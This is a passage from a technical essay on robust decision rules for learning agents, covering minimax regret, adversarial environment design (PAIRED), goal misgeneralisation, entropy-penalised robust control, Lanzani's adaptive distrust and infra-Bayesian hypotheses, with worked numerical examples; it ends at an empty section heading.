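The standard objection to minimax regret is that an option the agent rejects can change which of the others it picks. If a fourth action is added that has payoffs of 0 in A, 0 in B and 90 in C, the best achievable payoff in C rises from 40 to 90, so the three original actions each have 50 more regret there. The largest regrets are now 90 for bold, 70 for hedged, 60 for steady and 100 for the new action. The agent switches from hedged to steady, even though it rejects the new action and the payoffs of hedged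 and steady have not changed.

The original game already has this problem. If bold and hedged are the only actions, their largest regrets are 20 and 25, so the agent plays bold. When steady is also available, the agent plays hedged instead.

Raising the benchmark in C doesn't change how an expected utility maximiser or a maximin agent ranks the actions. For the maximiser, it raises every action's average regret by the same amount. The maximin agent scores each action only by that action's payoffs, which don't depend on the benchmark.

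Letting the agent randomise helps in the first example but not in general. With all four actions available, the best mixture plays bold with probability 10/19 and the new action with probability 9/19, for a largest regret of 47.4, so the agent does use the new action. If the new action yields 50 in C instead of 90, the best mixture is 10/11 hedged and 1/11 steady. Without the new action, it is 8/9 hedged and 1/9 bold, so adding the action again changes the choice even though the agent never plays it.

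A better reply is that regret measures what the agent gives up, and the new action changes that. Once 90 is available in C, choosing hedged there gives up 70 instead of 20. Nehring defended his own rule in a similar way. I find this convincing for a manager whom others will judge in hindsight, but much less so for someone who only wants the payoff, since hedged still yields 20 in C and steady still yields 40.

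A practical reply to this objection is that the set of options is often fixed. A designer who trains a neural network to walk through mazes chooses among the policies the network can represent, and that set doesn't change during training. The objection then applies to the designer's decision about what counts as achievable, because a higher benchmark in one environment makes the agent put more weight on doing well there.

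### Computing the least favourable prior

*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) studies the same game for agents that learn over many steps in an unknown Markov decision process. It uses regret instead of utility because nature could otherwise pick a prior under which every reward is zero.

*Bayesian regret* compares the agent with an oracle that knows the actual environment, and *Bayes-optimal regret* compares it with an oracle that knows only the prior. With weights of 4/9 and 5/9, the first oracle earns 66.7 on average and the second earns 44.4. An agent that plays steady earns 40, so its Bayesian regret is 26.7 and its Bayes-optimal regret is 4.4.

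With Bayesian regret, the game has a value if there are finitely many environments, states and actions, the reward function is known, the horizon is fixed and the agent can randomise. With Bayes-optimal regret, the game has no value whenever two environments have no optimal policy in common. An agent that sees nature's prior first can match the second oracle, so its regret is 0. If the agent has to commit first, nature can choose a prior that puts all its probability on A or on C, and the regret is again 22.2.

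The agent's ability to randomise also matters. In the three-action game, an agent limited to single actions can guarantee a regret of no more than 25 if it moves first, but 22.2 if it sees the prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that games with deterministic policies generally have no value, and leave open the case of infinite families of priors. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) extends their theorem to continuous states and actions, under extra conditions such as continuity of the regret.

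Their first algorithm searches for the least favourable prior by ruling out priors that can't be it. It needs a finite list of environments and a way to compute the best policy for any given prior. The three-action game without B shows how it works. The algorithm starts with equal weights on A and C. The best action is then bold, which has no regret in A and 40 in C. Bold would have less expected regret if C were less likely, so the algorithm discards every prior with a weight below 1/2 on C. At a weight of 3/4 on C, the best action is steady, which has regret only in A, so the algorithm discards everything above 3/4. At 5/8 the best action is hedged, which has more regret in A than in C, so the algorithm discards everything above 5/8. The least favourable prior has a weight of 5/9 on C, which is within the remaining range of 1/2 to 5/8.

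With more environments, there is a high probability that each cut removes at least a third of the remaining priors by volume, so that twenty cuts leave at most about 0.03%. Finding the best policy each time takes the most computation and is feasible only for short horizons.

The second algorithm, *gradient descent-ascent*, works on larger problems. It samples environments from the current prior, adjusts the policy slightly to lower the regret, adjusts the prior slightly to raise it, and repeats. For a finite list of environments and a simple kind of policy, it provably reaches a point where small changes to the policy barely help, though a very different policy might still be better. The bound on the number of iterations grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the horizon. There is no guarantee for infinite families of environments.

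In the experiments, the least favourable prior depended on the problem. For a slot machine with two arms and a discount factor of 0.9, it treated the arms identically and was nearly uniform over their payout rates, with slightly more weight near 0 and 1. With more arms or a higher discount factor, it put less weight on these extremes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues generated five sets of 16 random environments and compared the minimax policy with the best policy for a uniform prior. The minimax policy had a significantly lower worst-case regret. They also tested policies on an infinite family of environments with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, using six priors. The approximate minimax policy was the most robust overall. Six priors are a small sample of those possible, so this result is evidence of robustness but doesn't guarantee worst-case performance.

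### Letting an adversary build the training environments

Gradient descent-ascent shifts weight towards the environments where the agent has the most to gain, so it is a way of choosing what to train on. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea. A developer supplies an environment that has free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a program sets these parameters during training.

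The usual ways of setting an environment's parameters correspond to older decision rules. *Domain randomisation* draws the parameters at random, which amounts to Laplace's principle of treating possibilities as equally likely. It rarely produces anything like a maze, because randomly placed blocks seldom form corridors. Training an adversary to minimise the agent's reward follows Wald's maximin rule, but the adversary soon learns to wall off the goal, and the agent can learn nothing from a maze it can't solve.

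Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains an adversary to maximise regret instead. Computing regret requires the best achievable reward, which nobody knows in a new maze, so PAIRED uses a second agent to estimate it. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. The *protagonist*, which is the agent the developer wants to train, and a second agent, the *antagonist*, each attempt it several times.
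3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.

If the maze has no solution, both agents score 0 and the adversary gets no reward. When the protagonist fails, the adversary gets more reward for an easy maze than for a hard one, because an agent that reaches the goal after $M$ of at most $T$ steps scores $1-0.9M/T$. With a limit of 250 steps, the regret is then 0.93 if the antagonist solves the maze in 20 steps, but only 0.28 if it takes 200. The adversary therefore starts with short mazes and has to build longer ones as the protagonist learns to solve them.

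Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy minimises the largest regret if the protagonist, antagonist and adversary reach a Nash equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist could not do better by changing their strategies together. If those two could do better together, the equilibrium ensures only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. Training may also never reach an equilibrium.

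The trained agents faced hand-designed mazes they had never seen. PAIRED agents solved the maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and the one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a reward-minimising adversary managed 10% and 0%, and those trained with domain randomisation never solved either. In a simulation of a hopping robot, the reward-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero once it could push at full strength, whereas PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible.

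### When regret picks out success

Another of their theorems concerns tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. If the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of scores within either class, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimax regret chooses such a policy.

Maximin and averaging can both fail to choose such a policy. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0 in each of two environments, and another gives 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin selects the first option because its worst reward is 0 rather than −1. For averaging, suppose there are five environments and a reward of 75 counts as a success. A safe option gives 75 in every environment, while five other options each give 0 in a different environment and 100 in the other four. Each of these five averages 80, so an agent that weights the environments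 equally prefers them to the safe option, even though their largest regret is 100 and the safe option's is 25.

However, the theorem is about expected scores. An agent that picks one of the five risky options with equal probability has an expected score of 80 in every environment, so its largest regret is 20. It would rank above the safe option under minimax regret, even though it would fail one time in five.

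### Why a Bayesian might build such an agent

A designer with beliefs about the environment could write them down and build a Bayesian agent. Dennis (2023), in *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, argues that writing them down can take an impractical amount of detail, in which case even a Bayesian designer may do best to build a non-Bayesian agent.

Dennis reads worst-case rules as claims about how the agent's own policy will perform. Minimising the worst-case regret corresponds to telling the agent that "the policy is likely to incur high loss". People often make such claims. For example, someone told that they probably won't be able to fix an engine learns something useful about the engine without being told how it works.

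A theorem in the 2020 paper gives this a mathematical form. It covers any ranking of finitely many deterministic policies that never places a policy above another whose worst outcome is better than the first's best, and that ranks policies equally if their outcomes are certain and equal. Maximising expected utility can always reproduce such a ranking if the probabilities of the environments may depend on the policy. An ordinary Bayesian uses the same probabilities for every policy, whereas minimax regret gives more probability to environments where the policy being evaluated does badly compared with the others.

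### Where regret-based training goes wrong

PAIRED underestimates regret when the antagonist is weak. If neither agent can solve a solvable maze, the estimated regret is 0 and the adversary gets no reward for building it. Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the antagonist by using whichever agent in a group currently performed best. The results got worse, possibly because the adversary could no longer coordinate with a fixed partner.

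The way the adversary built mazes also mattered. In one version it chose where to put each object, and in another it went through the grid square by square and chose what to put in each. The longest paths that agents learned to solve averaged about 15 steps with the first version and about 2 with the second. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary of the second kind mostly produces impossible mazes, so the agents have nothing to learn and the adversary has no regret to guide it.

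Even if regret were measured exactly, training could still neglect some environments. In the three-action game, the least favourable prior gives B no weight, so an adversary that has found this prior never shows the agent B. A policy could have a regret of 22 in B without raising its largest regret, and training would not correct it. This happens whenever some regret is unavoidable, because the adversary can keep choosing environments where the agent cannot improve.

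### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can also be skilled at pursuing a goal its designer never intended. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. It may learn to go to the corner instead, and then walk past the cheese when someone moves it. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, and reaching the corner is a *proxy goal*.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) why ordinary training allows goal misgeneralization. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of average reward, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in every maze after training, the mouse could lose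 all of its reward. They prove that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

Minimax regret rules it out. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze, and the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0. Any policy whose maximum regret is within 0.01 of that has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, and therefore in any mixture of mazes the mouse meets later. If the agent can't see which environment it is in, the bound has to include the regret that no policy can avoid, such as the 22.2 in the three-action game.

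The experiments used three kinds of maze and varied the share of training mazes that distinguished the true goal from the proxy. With domain randomisation, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the three kinds unless this share was around 10%. In the third, 1% was enough. The regret-based methods kept a store of mazes with high estimated regret and trained agents on those. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, agents trained with any of these methods learned the right goal at 1%, and with some methods at lower shares. The most advanced method also made random edits to its stored mazes. When it used the exact best score for each maze, agents learned the right goal at every share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

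Exact scores are rarely available, so the practical estimate of regret was the highest score the agent had ever achieved in a maze minus its current average. This estimate failed in a task where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The mazes that exposed the wrong goal had few chests, and the mouse seldom scored well in them by chance, so their estimated regret was low. The method that edits mazes then did worse than domain randomisation.

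Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare mazes, where a designer is perhaps least likely to have checked it. And the adversary needs a way to reach those mazes. If none appear in training, a method that only stores and replays mazes can't find them, but a method that also edits mazes may still find them if its edits can move the cheese.

### What an agent with low regret must know

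A mouse that finds the cheese wherever it is must take account of how changes in the maze affect its reward. More generally, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A *causal model* specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict what will happen if someone intervenes to change one of them.

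The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent bets on whether a machine will work, winning 1 if it is right, and an observer wants to know the probability $q$ that the machine works when left alone. The observer tells the agent that the machine will be left alone with probability $p$, and that otherwise someone will switch it off. The best policy is to bet that the machine will work whenever $pq$ is more than 1/2. If the agent changes its bet at $p = 0.625$, then $q$ must be 0.8. The observer can intervene on other variables in the same way to find out which of them affect the machine and by how much.

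An imperfect agent's bets give the observer a less precise estimate of $q$. If the agent may lose up to 0.1 per bet, it could change its bet anywhere between $p = 0.5625$ and $p = 0.6875$, so that estimate could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. In general, the error in the model grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and weak causal links may not show up at all. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

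The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must do well under interventions on every variable in the environment, including mixtures of interventions, without further training. It is told which intervention occurred, which makes its task easier and the theorem stronger. The proof also requires that the agent's decision not affect the variables that determine its utility, just as a doctor's diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient has. This excludes most of the problems discussed so far, in which actions change the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

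Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ steps in sequence, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. An observer can then work out the probability $P$ of any transition between states from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

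$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer estimates a transition's probability by offering the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which one it pursues. If the true probability is 0.5, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of up to 101 steps lets the observer estimate it to within 0.075. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent allows the same accuracy if its goals run to 901 steps.

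The result assumes that the agent sees the full state and can reach every state from every other, so there are no traps. It also requires goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes even if nothing definite about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy. Neither theorem applies to an agent like AIQI, which predicts its own returns without a model of the world, because AIQI pursues a single reward and can learn from experience after its environment changes.

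## Distrusting one's model by an adjustable amount

An agent that has learned a model of its environment must decide how far to trust it. An expected utility maximiser trusts its probabilities completely, and a maximin agent ignores them. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent took a rule from control engineering that allows any degree of trust in between. In *robust control*, the agent imagines an adversary that can change the model's probabilities to make the agent's action turn out badly, but incurs a penalty for the change. The designer sets the strength of the penalty, λ.

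### What nature pays

Suppose the model gives environment $i$ probability $\pi_i$, and an action yields $U_i$ there. Nature picks other probabilities $p_i$ and pays λ times the *relative entropy* of $p$ from $\pi$:

$$R(p\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{\pi_i}$$

This is another name for the KL divergence. It is zero if nature changes nothing, and it is large if $p$ gives a lot of weight to something the model considers unlikely. The agent scores each action by

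$$V = \min_p \Big[\sum_i p_i U_i + \lambda R(p\,\|\,\pi)\Big]$$

and takes the action with the highest score.

Hansen and Sargent solve for nature's choice with a Lagrange multiplier. It is quicker to write down the answer and check it. Let

$$Z = \sum_i \pi_i e^{-U_i/\lambda} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p^*_i = \frac{\pi_i e^{-U_i/\lambda}}{Z}$$

The $p^*_i$ add up to 1, and they shift weight towards environments where the action does badly. Substituting them into the definition of relative entropy gives, for any $p$,

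$$\sum_i p_i U_i + \lambda R(p\,\|\,\pi) = \lambda R(p\,\|\,p^*) - \lambda \ln Z$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $p$, and it is never negative and is zero when $p = p^*$. So nature picks $p^*$, and the action's value is

$$V = -\lambda \ln \sum_i \pi_i e^{-U_i/\lambda}$$

which is minus λ times the logarithm of the expected value of $e^{-U/\lambda}$. With the original beliefs of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the three actions have these values:

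| λ | bold | hedged | steady | choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (expected utility) | 87.5 | 70 | 40 | bold |
| 100 | 83.2 | 69.1 | 40 | bold |
| 20 | 53.9 | 62.2 | 40 | hedged |
| 5 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 40 | steady |
| approaching 0 (maximin) | 0 | 20 | 40 | steady |

The agent switches from bold to hedged when λ falls to about 28, and from hedged to steady at about 6.7. Steady is always worth 40 because its payoff is the same everywhere, so changing the probabilities doesn't affect its value.

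The probabilities nature chooses depend on the agent's action. At λ = 20, nature raises the probability of C from 5% to 74% against bold, but only to 41% against hedged, where C does less damage. Bold's expected payoff under the changed probabilities is 17.1, and adding nature's penalty of 36.8 for the change gives 53.9.

A designer could set a fixed limit on the relative entropy nature can use, instead of a penalty for each unit. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online economics lecture, calls the version with a limit *constraint preferences* and the version with a penalty *multiplier preferences*. Constraint preferences are a case of maximin with a credal set, here the set of all distributions within the limit. Both versions give the same worst-case formula for any single action, but they can rank actions differently. With a penalty of 20 per unit, the worst-case distribution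 has a relative entropy of 1.84 for bold and 0.62 for hedged, whereas a fixed limit would be the same for both.

The formula is older than this interpretation. Jacobson used it in control theory in 1973 for an agent that trusts its model but is especially averse to risk. If utility is normally distributed, the formula subtracts the variance divided by 2λ from the mean. Because the same formula describes both kinds of agent, choices alone can't show whether an agent fears risk or doubts its model. This matters in finance, where investors seem to demand implausibly large rewards for bearing risk. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* describes work by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent showing that modest doubts about the model can explain the same asset prices as very strong risk aversion.

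### Events the model rules out

Nature could always have picked the true probabilities, $Q$. The agent's score for an action is therefore at most the action's true expected utility plus the price of changing $\pi$ into $Q$:

$$\text{true expected utility} \;\ge\; V - \lambda R(Q\,\|\,\pi)$$

Making C certain carries a penalty of λ ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0λ. At λ = 20 the penalty is about 59.9 and the hedging agent's score is 62.2, so the agent is guaranteed at least the difference, 2.3, in C, though it actually gets 20.

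This guarantee doesn't require realizability. The model can get every probability wrong, as long as it assigns some probability to everything that can happen. Even a tiny probability helps a lot. Suppose the agent gives C a probability of one in a million, B 0.15 and A the rest, and that bold leads to a loss in C. An expected utility maximiser would give up bold only if that loss exceeded about 20 million, whereas the robust agent with λ = 100 would give it up once the loss exceeded about 1,130.

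If the model's probability of C is exactly zero, the agent loses its protection against C. Any $p$ that gives C positive weight then has infinite relative entropy, so its penalty is infinite for every λ above zero and nature never chooses it. In the formula, the term for C is zero times $e^{-U/\lambda}$, which is zero however bad the payoff. The agent at λ = 100 therefore plays bold even if bold would lose a million in C, as does the expected utility maximiser that gave C no weight. Lowering λ doesn't help. As λ approaches 0, the agent compares the lowest payoffs in A and B and chooses hedged because of B. It would choose hedged even if hedged also lost a million in C.

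An entropy penalty therefore protects against wrong probabilities on the environments in the model, but not against environments the model leaves out. A designer who wants protection from C has to think of it and include it, or at least include a catch-all environment with a small weight and a bad payoff.

### Letting the record determine the distrust

With a fixed λ, the agent distrusts a model equally whether it has predicted well or badly. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) makes the distrust depend on how well the model has predicted. The agent has a set of models, each giving the probabilities of outcomes for every action, and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. It calculates an action's robust value under each model, then averages these values using the current weights.

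Here, nature changes the probabilities within each model, not the weights on the models. In the three-action game, we treated A, B and C as three possible outcomes of a single model. If they were three separate models, each certain of its payoffs, nature couldn't change anything, and bold would again be worth 87.5 at any λ.

The agent measures its models' record with a *log-likelihood ratio*. This compares the probability of the data under the best-fitting model in the set with their probability under the best-fitting distribution of any kind:

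$$\text{LLR}_t = \ln\frac{\text{highest probability under any distribution}}{\text{highest probability under a model in the set}}$$

Write *distrust* for 1/λ, so that more distrust means a lower price for nature. Lanzani's main rule sets it to the average log-likelihood ratio per step, divided by a constant $c$:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_t} = \frac{\text{LLR}_t}{c\,t}$$

If one of the models is true, the average and the distrust both go to zero. If none is true, the average approaches the relative entropy of the truth from the best model, and some distrust remains.

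Lanzani illustrates the need for this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Each round, the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays 0. The agent has two models, in which the chance of heads is 0.9 or 0.4, and initially gives each a weight of one half. The second fits better, so an expected utility maximiser becomes sure of it and bets on tails forever. It expects to gain 0.2 per round but loses 0.2 on average, while staying out would guarantee 0.

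Under Lanzani's rule, the same agent comes to distrust its model. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the record is about 3,300 times as probable under a 0.6 chance of heads as under the agent's 0.4 model. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore 8.1, or 0.081 per toss. With $c = 0.1$, the distrust is 0.81 and the robust value of betting on tails is −0.19, so the agent doesn't bet. With any $c$ above 0.2, however, it would trust its model enough to keep betting on tails and losing.

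An agent that doesn't bet still has a regret of 0.2 per round, because betting on heads would earn that much. It discovers that its models are poor but never adds a better one.

### When each rule emerges

Lanzani wants a rule for setting distrust to be *safe* and *consistent*. A rule is safe if the agent's long-run average payoff is at least what the agent could guarantee against every possible outcome, up to a small tolerance. It is consistent if the agent does nearly as well as possible whenever one of its models is true or very close to true. For any tolerance and any decision problem that meets certain conditions, some $c$ gives Lanzani's rule both properties. In some problems, a rule fails to have at least one of them if its distrust becomes vanishingly small, or unboundedly large, relative to the average log-likelihood ratio.

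The main condition is that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. This excludes slot machines, where pulling one arm gives no information about another. In another version of the paper, Lanzani drops the condition and weakens consistency. An agent with a nearly correct model may then lose as much as a Bayesian with a correctly specified model could lose by never learning what its other actions are worth.

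If no model correctly predicts the results of the action that the agent settles on, its long-run behaviour depends on how its distrust compares with the average log-likelihood ratio:

| Distrust compared with the average ratio | Long-run rule | Result with the coin |
|---|---|---|
| becomes negligible | expected utility under the best-fitting models | bets on tails, loses 0.2 per round |
| stays proportional | robust control, with λ equal to $c$ divided by the remaining misfit | stays out if $c$ is below 0.2 |
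| grows without limit | maximin over everything the models consider possible | stays out |

If a model does predict those results correctly, and distrust falls to zero whenever the average ratio does, the agent ends up maximising expected utility, though it can still be wrong about its other actions.

Dividing the log-likelihood ratio by $\sqrt{t}$ instead of $t$ gives the most demanding type of agent, which Lanzani compares to people who expect small samples to match the true probabilities closely. This agent overreacts to small errors in its model. If the coin landed heads 41% of the time, the 0.4 model would be almost right, and betting on tails would earn 0.18 per round. But the ratio would still grow in proportion to $t$, so the agent's distrust would grow like $\sqrt{t}$ and it would eventually stay out.

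Even an agent with unlimited distrust of its models guards only against outcomes that are possible under them. Lanzani also assumes that every outcome that can occur has positive probability under every model, so the theorems don't apply if any model rules out such an outcome.

### Cycles of trust and distrust

The agent's behaviour may never settle. In the earlier slot machine example, the safe arm pays 0.6 and the risky arm averages 0.5, but suppose the agent has become sure that the risky arm averages 0.8. Each risky pull adds about 0.22 to the log-likelihood ratio on average, while a safe pull adds nothing because the agent predicts it perfectly. The agent prefers the risky arm whenever its distrust is below about 1.9.

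With $c = 0.05$, the agent alternates between the arms because risky pulls push its distrust above 1.9 and safe pulls bring it back down. It ends up pulling the risky arm 43% of the time, which keeps its distrust near 1.9, and earns an average of 0.557 per round. With $c = 0.01$, it pulls the risky arm 8.5% of the time and averages 0.591, so a smaller $c$ brings its average closer to the safe payoff without ending the cycle.

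Lanzani applies the idea to central banks. Suppose a bank's models omit the effect of aggressive monetary policy, which makes inflation more variable. The models predict well under a conservative policy, so the bank comes to trust them and adopts an aggressive one. The models then predict badly, and the bank returns to a conservative policy.

Distrust can also make a bad decision worse. In another of Lanzani's examples, a buyer doesn't realise that sellers with higher asking prices tend to have better goods, and so bids too low. When past results don't fit the buyer's model, the buyer trusts it less, and a bid of 0 becomes more attractive because its result is certain. The buyer may then withdraw from the market, even though the right response was to bid more.

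### Preferring simple worst cases

In a working paper from MIT, Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, try to remove the cycles. Their agent worries mainly about disasters with a simple description. Nature pays an additional price μ for spreading its probabilities over many outcomes, measured by the *entropy* $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$:

$$\min_p \Big[\sum_i p_i U_i + \lambda R(p\,\|\,\pi) + \mu H(p)\Big]$$

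A higher μ makes nature's choice more concentrated. Suppose a risky action has a payoff of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and λ is 1. Nature lowers the chance of success to 0.462 when μ is 0, and to 0.437 when μ is 0.4. A safe action has the same payoff in every outcome, so nature gains nothing by concentrating on any one of them.

The main theorem concerns an agent with one safe and one risky action, whose μ rises and falls with its distrust. Suppose its distrust stays within fixed limits, and nature's probabilities against the safe action are more spread out, by some minimum amount, whenever the risky action looks at least as good. Then a strong enough preference for simplicity, within a limit set by the maximum distrust, makes the agent settle on the safe action. This raises its long-run payoff if the safe action is better, as it is with the slot machine, but lowers it if the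 risky action is better.

The effect is weaker than their numerical example suggests. They give the safe action a payoff of 0.4 and report that the agent switches to it when μ is large enough. But under their formulas, the risky action scores higher at every μ. The agent does switch if the safe payoff is 0.55.

The assumption about spread can also fail. In the three-action game at λ = 20, nature leaves the probabilities against steady at 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, which have an entropy of 0.61, while its probabilities against hedged have an entropy of 1.03. A preference for simplicity therefore favours hedged over steady here, although steady is the safe action.

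### Choosing λ

No value of λ is right for every problem, since λ is measured in units of utility. If all the payoffs double, λ must double to leave the choices unchanged.

One common method of choosing λ uses statistical tests. The designer picks a value, finds nature's probabilities under it, and calculates how often a likelihood-ratio test on the available data would confuse them with the model. The average chance of a mistake is called the *detection error probability*. If it is close to one half, the two are hard to tell apart with the available data, so the agent has reason to worry about the alternative. If it is close to zero, the agent would already have noticed the difference. Hansen, Sargent and Wang use this method in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* to limit how much robustness they allow.

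Suppose the designer has recorded one past draw from A, B and C. For bold at λ = 100, nature's probabilities are 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11. The test picks the model if the draw was A and nature's probabilities otherwise. It is wrong 20% of the time if the model is true and 68% of the time if nature's probabilities are true, an average of 44%. At λ = 20 the average is 14%. With more records the test makes fewer mistakes, so the designer can justify less distrust. *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* instead chooses acceptable error rates for a future test and derives the size of the set of alternatives from them.

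This method identifies errors that could have escaped notice, whether or not they are likely. A designer can judge how likely they are by looking directly at nature's probabilities, as the statistician I. J. Good recommended in 1952 for worst-case priors in general. A designer who finds a 74% chance of C absurd should set λ above 20.

Lanzani's rule adjusts λ automatically, but the designer must still choose $c$, and no single $c$ works for every problem. With the coin, $c$ had to be below 0.2, a limit that depends on the stakes, the models and the true chance of heads, and the designer doesn't know the last of these. Lanzani reports that Compte and Postlewaite suggest choosing the amount of distrust that gives the agent the highest average utility in practice. That is sensible if the designer can test the agent in many realistic environments, but the designer has to know which environments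 are realistic.

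## Combining a prior with worst-case hypotheses

An agent that distrusts its whole model by one adjustable amount ignores that most models are good for predicting some things and useless for others. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but not what the people in the house will do, especially if they adjust to the robot.

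Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel designed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents in this position. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes only part of the environment, so it is a credal set containing every environment with certain regularities. The agent keeps a Bayesian prior over its hypotheses and assumes the worst case within each one.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

In early posts, Kosoy called such hypotheses *incomplete models*. A simple one specifies only that two bits always differ. A complete model would also specify the probability that the first bit is 1. The incomplete model contains every distribution under which the pair is certain to be 01 or 10.

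In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the 2020 post that launched the current theory, Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa Kosoy mention a sequence in which every other bit is 0. The remaining bits may follow no rule that a program could compute, so the agent can't hope to learn the true distribution, but it can learn about the zeros. Kosoy had already proved that if a forecaster has a countable list of such regularities, its forecasts come to agree with every one that holds.

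Infra-Bayesianism was meant to give guarantees without realizability. Simulating an environment usually takes more computation than the agent can do, especially if the environment contains other agents of similar power, as in the grain-of-truth problem. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* adds that no agent can even consider every possible environment. Kosoy has a related objection to universal priors, which people often justify by saying that we live in a simple universe. A real agent would need a computable version of the prior, which assumes that the universe also takes little computation to simulate, and ours doesn't. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only some simple regularities that it can exploit with little computation.

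Kosoy's first version of the agent used minimax regret, and a later one used maximin, mainly because the mathematics was simpler. The change loses little generality, because maximin gives the same choices as minimax regret if the designer first subtracts from every utility the best utility achievable in that environment. The adjusted utility is then minus the regret, so maximizing its worst case minimizes the largest regret.

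### Averaging over worst cases

Let $K_i$ be the set of environments that hypothesis $i$ allows, and $w_i$ its weight. The agent picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_i w_i \min_{Q \in K_i} V_Q^\pi$$

where $V_Q^\pi$ is the policy's expected utility in environment $Q$. If every set contains a single environment, this is the ordinary Bayesian mixture. If there is only one hypothesis, it is maximin.

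In the three-action game, suppose the agent has one hypothesis, under which C has a probability between 0.05 and some upper limit, and A and B split the remaining probability equally. As before, the worst case for bold and hedged is that C's probability equals the upper limit.

| Upper limit on C | bold | hedged | steady | choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71.3 | 65.1 | 40 | bold |
| 0.2 | 60 | 58 | 40 | bold |
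| 0.4 | 45 | 48.5 | 40 | hedged |
| 0.6 | 30 | 39 | 40 | steady |

The agent switches from bold to hedged at a limit of about 0.27 and from hedged to steady at about 0.58.

Suppose the agent has two hypotheses, a narrow one with a limit of 0.1 and a wide one with a limit of 0.9. With equal weights, bold scores (67.5 + 7.5)/2 = 37.5, steady scores 40 and hedged scores 43.75, so the agent hedges. If the narrow hypothesis has a weight of 0.9, bold scores highest, at 61.5. A maximin agent that considered both hypotheses possible would assume a 90% chance of C and play steady whatever their weights.

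A single credal set would give the same averages, with a limit of 0.5 in the equal-weight case and 0.18 in the other. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule therefore already covers any single choice the agent makes. Kosoy accepts this and describes the contribution as combining imprecise probability with the theory of learning from repeated decisions.

The prior also removes a weakness of plain maximin, which can't rank policies if the agent gets no reward in one possible environment no matter what it does. In an example from the discussion of Diffractor and Vanessa's post, an agent playing a slot machine gives 5% weight to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including a fatal meteor strike. In the worst case under that hypothesis, the agent dies whichever arm it pulls, so the hypothesis adds the same amount to every score and the agent plays as if it had ruled the meteor out. If some actions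 would still have value with a meteor on the way, such as saying goodbye to loved ones, that value counts only in proportion to the 5%. If the agent's only hypothesis allowed for the meteor, the agent would spend much of its time saying goodbye.

Other extreme hypotheses do not drop out. Under some of them, any departure from one exact course of action leads to ruin, and an agent that gives such a hypothesis enough weight follows that course, much as AIXI does under a dogmatic prior. Infra-Bayesianism deals with misspecification but does not solve the problem of traps. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which also plans for the worst environment in a set, avoids traps but assumes realizability.

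### A guarantee without a true hypothesis about everything

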